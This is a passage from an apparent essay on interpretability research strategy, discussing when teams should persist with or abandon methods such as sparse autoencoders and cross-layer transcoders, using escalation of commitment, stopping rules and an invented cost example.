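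A team deciding now is also in a different position from either laboratory in 2025, because it can download transcoders for all the Gemma 3 models and try attribution graphs on its own problem before training anything. A trial that once needed a large training run may now take days. If the trial goes badly, it could save the team most of a year of work, though a good result would not prove that a new refinement will succeed.

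### Staying too long and leaving too early

People who have chosen a course of action may put more into it when it goes badly, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked business students to play executives who split research funds between two divisions of a company. Students whose chosen division did badly gave it more money in the next round than did students who had inherited the choice from someone else. Feeling responsible for the first decision seems to have made them want to justify it.

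Research teams are open to the same pressure, because the people who invented a method often decide whether to continue it. In early 2024, DeepMind's SAE team judged its work by reconstruction, which kept improving but could not show whether the method was failing at anything that mattered. The team was not ignoring bad results, so this is not a clear case of escalation.

Continuing after a disappointment can also be reasonable. The decision should depend on the time still needed, not on the money and time already spent. In the invented example, a team at the start needs a 0.3 chance of success to justify a full year. Halfway through, spending the remaining six months on other work would be worth only 1.5, so a 0.15 chance is enough to justify continuing. This argument fails if the finish date keeps moving. A team that learns after six months that it still needs a year needs a 0.3 chance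 again.

Leaving too early is harder to notice, because a team that drops a method seldom finds out what it would have achieved. For example, a team that gave up on SAE steering after its poor scores in *AxBench* would have missed the much better results that other researchers later got from existing SAEs by choosing features more carefully. However, prompting still worked better, so a team that only wanted effective steering would have lost little by leaving.

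In the invented example, a team loses 7.75 units if it rejects a refinement that would have succeeded, and 2.25 if it continues with one that will fail. The first mistake is rarer, because most refinements in the example would fail. With the imperfect trial, the average loss is 0.31 units from wrongly stopping and 0.54 from wrongly continuing. If good refinements were more common, a team should make its trial easier to pass.

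A team can guard against both mistakes by writing down, when it decides, what would change its mind. Smith and colleagues partly did this by naming what could bring them back to fundamental SAE research, but they did not specify how much progress they would need to see.

### Stopping rules

Google DeepMind's two-week limit on exploration is one way to prevent drift. The team advises researchers to set the period in advance and to step back every few days to ask what they have found. When the time is up, they should look for an objective test of their ideas, preferably with the help of someone outside the project. If they find none but want to continue, they may extend the work once, for another fixed period.

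The two-week limit is flexible, and its main purpose is to ensure that someone deliberately decides what to do next. A team that sees progress can continue, and a team that sees none can try another approach to the same problem. Google DeepMind also says that two weeks is too short for some research, such as developing new architectures, and that the period should depend on how long the experiments take.

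Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 20 days on a machine with eight processors, so a two-week limit would end the project before the first result. A team could still set a deadline for each stage of the work. It might start with public per-layer transcoders, then train a CLT on a small model, and pay for the large run only if both gave useful results.

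A stopping rule for a refinement should include a date, a test and a result that counts as failure. A team trying to explain attention could require that, within two months, its method shows why a model picked option B in a multiple-choice question, and that changing the features involved changes the answer as predicted. If the method fails either test, the team stops or tries another approach. "Continue while reconstruction improves" would be a poor stopping rule, because reconstruction can improve for years without making the method more useful.

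Anthropic's work on attention shows how a team can drop an approach and keep working on the problem. Anthropic had announced that superposition in attention was a priority, and it first tried a replacement layer, which proved hard to train. The team then studied narrower questions and soon explained attention scores through pairs of features. If it had interpreted the first failure strictly, it would have concluded that sparse methods could not explain attention.

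### Why some teams should stay when others leave

The best choice for one team depends on what other teams do. Suppose that four teams face the choice in the invented example without a trial. The first team to take up the other work produces 3 units, but each further team adds a fifth less than the one before, because the best problems go first:

$$3 + 2.4 + 1.92 + 1.54 = 8.86$$

If the fourth team refines the old method instead, it adds 2 units rather than 1.54, and the total rises to 9.32. Even if all four teams agree that refining is worth less than the first team's new project, the field does better if one of them refines the old method. A second team doing so would add only 1.6 units, less than the 1.92 it would add elsewhere.

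Google DeepMind's advice to move to practical tasks is consistent with this, because it is about where the next researcher should work, not where the whole field should. Nanda goes further and thinks interpretability itself is probably too popular compared with other AI safety work. But if everyone follows this kind of advice at once, too many researchers move to the neglected area and nobody is left in the old one.

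Researchers who leave a method also depend on other teams continuing to work on it. DeepMind, for example, said it might return to fundamental SAE research if someone made significant progress on the core problems. Those teams should take different approaches, because four groups that train the same kind of transcoder on the same model are likely to fail for the same reason. A group that works with neurons or sparse models may succeed where they don't.

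A division of labour works only if teams share what they learn. One commenter on Gao's essay welcomed the different approaches at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, provided both keep publishing. Neuronpedia hopes for more collaboration between organisations. It hosted the joint review and released tutorials, software and CLTs for open models alongside it. Outsiders can also use the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders to continue the work that DeepMind chose not to lead.
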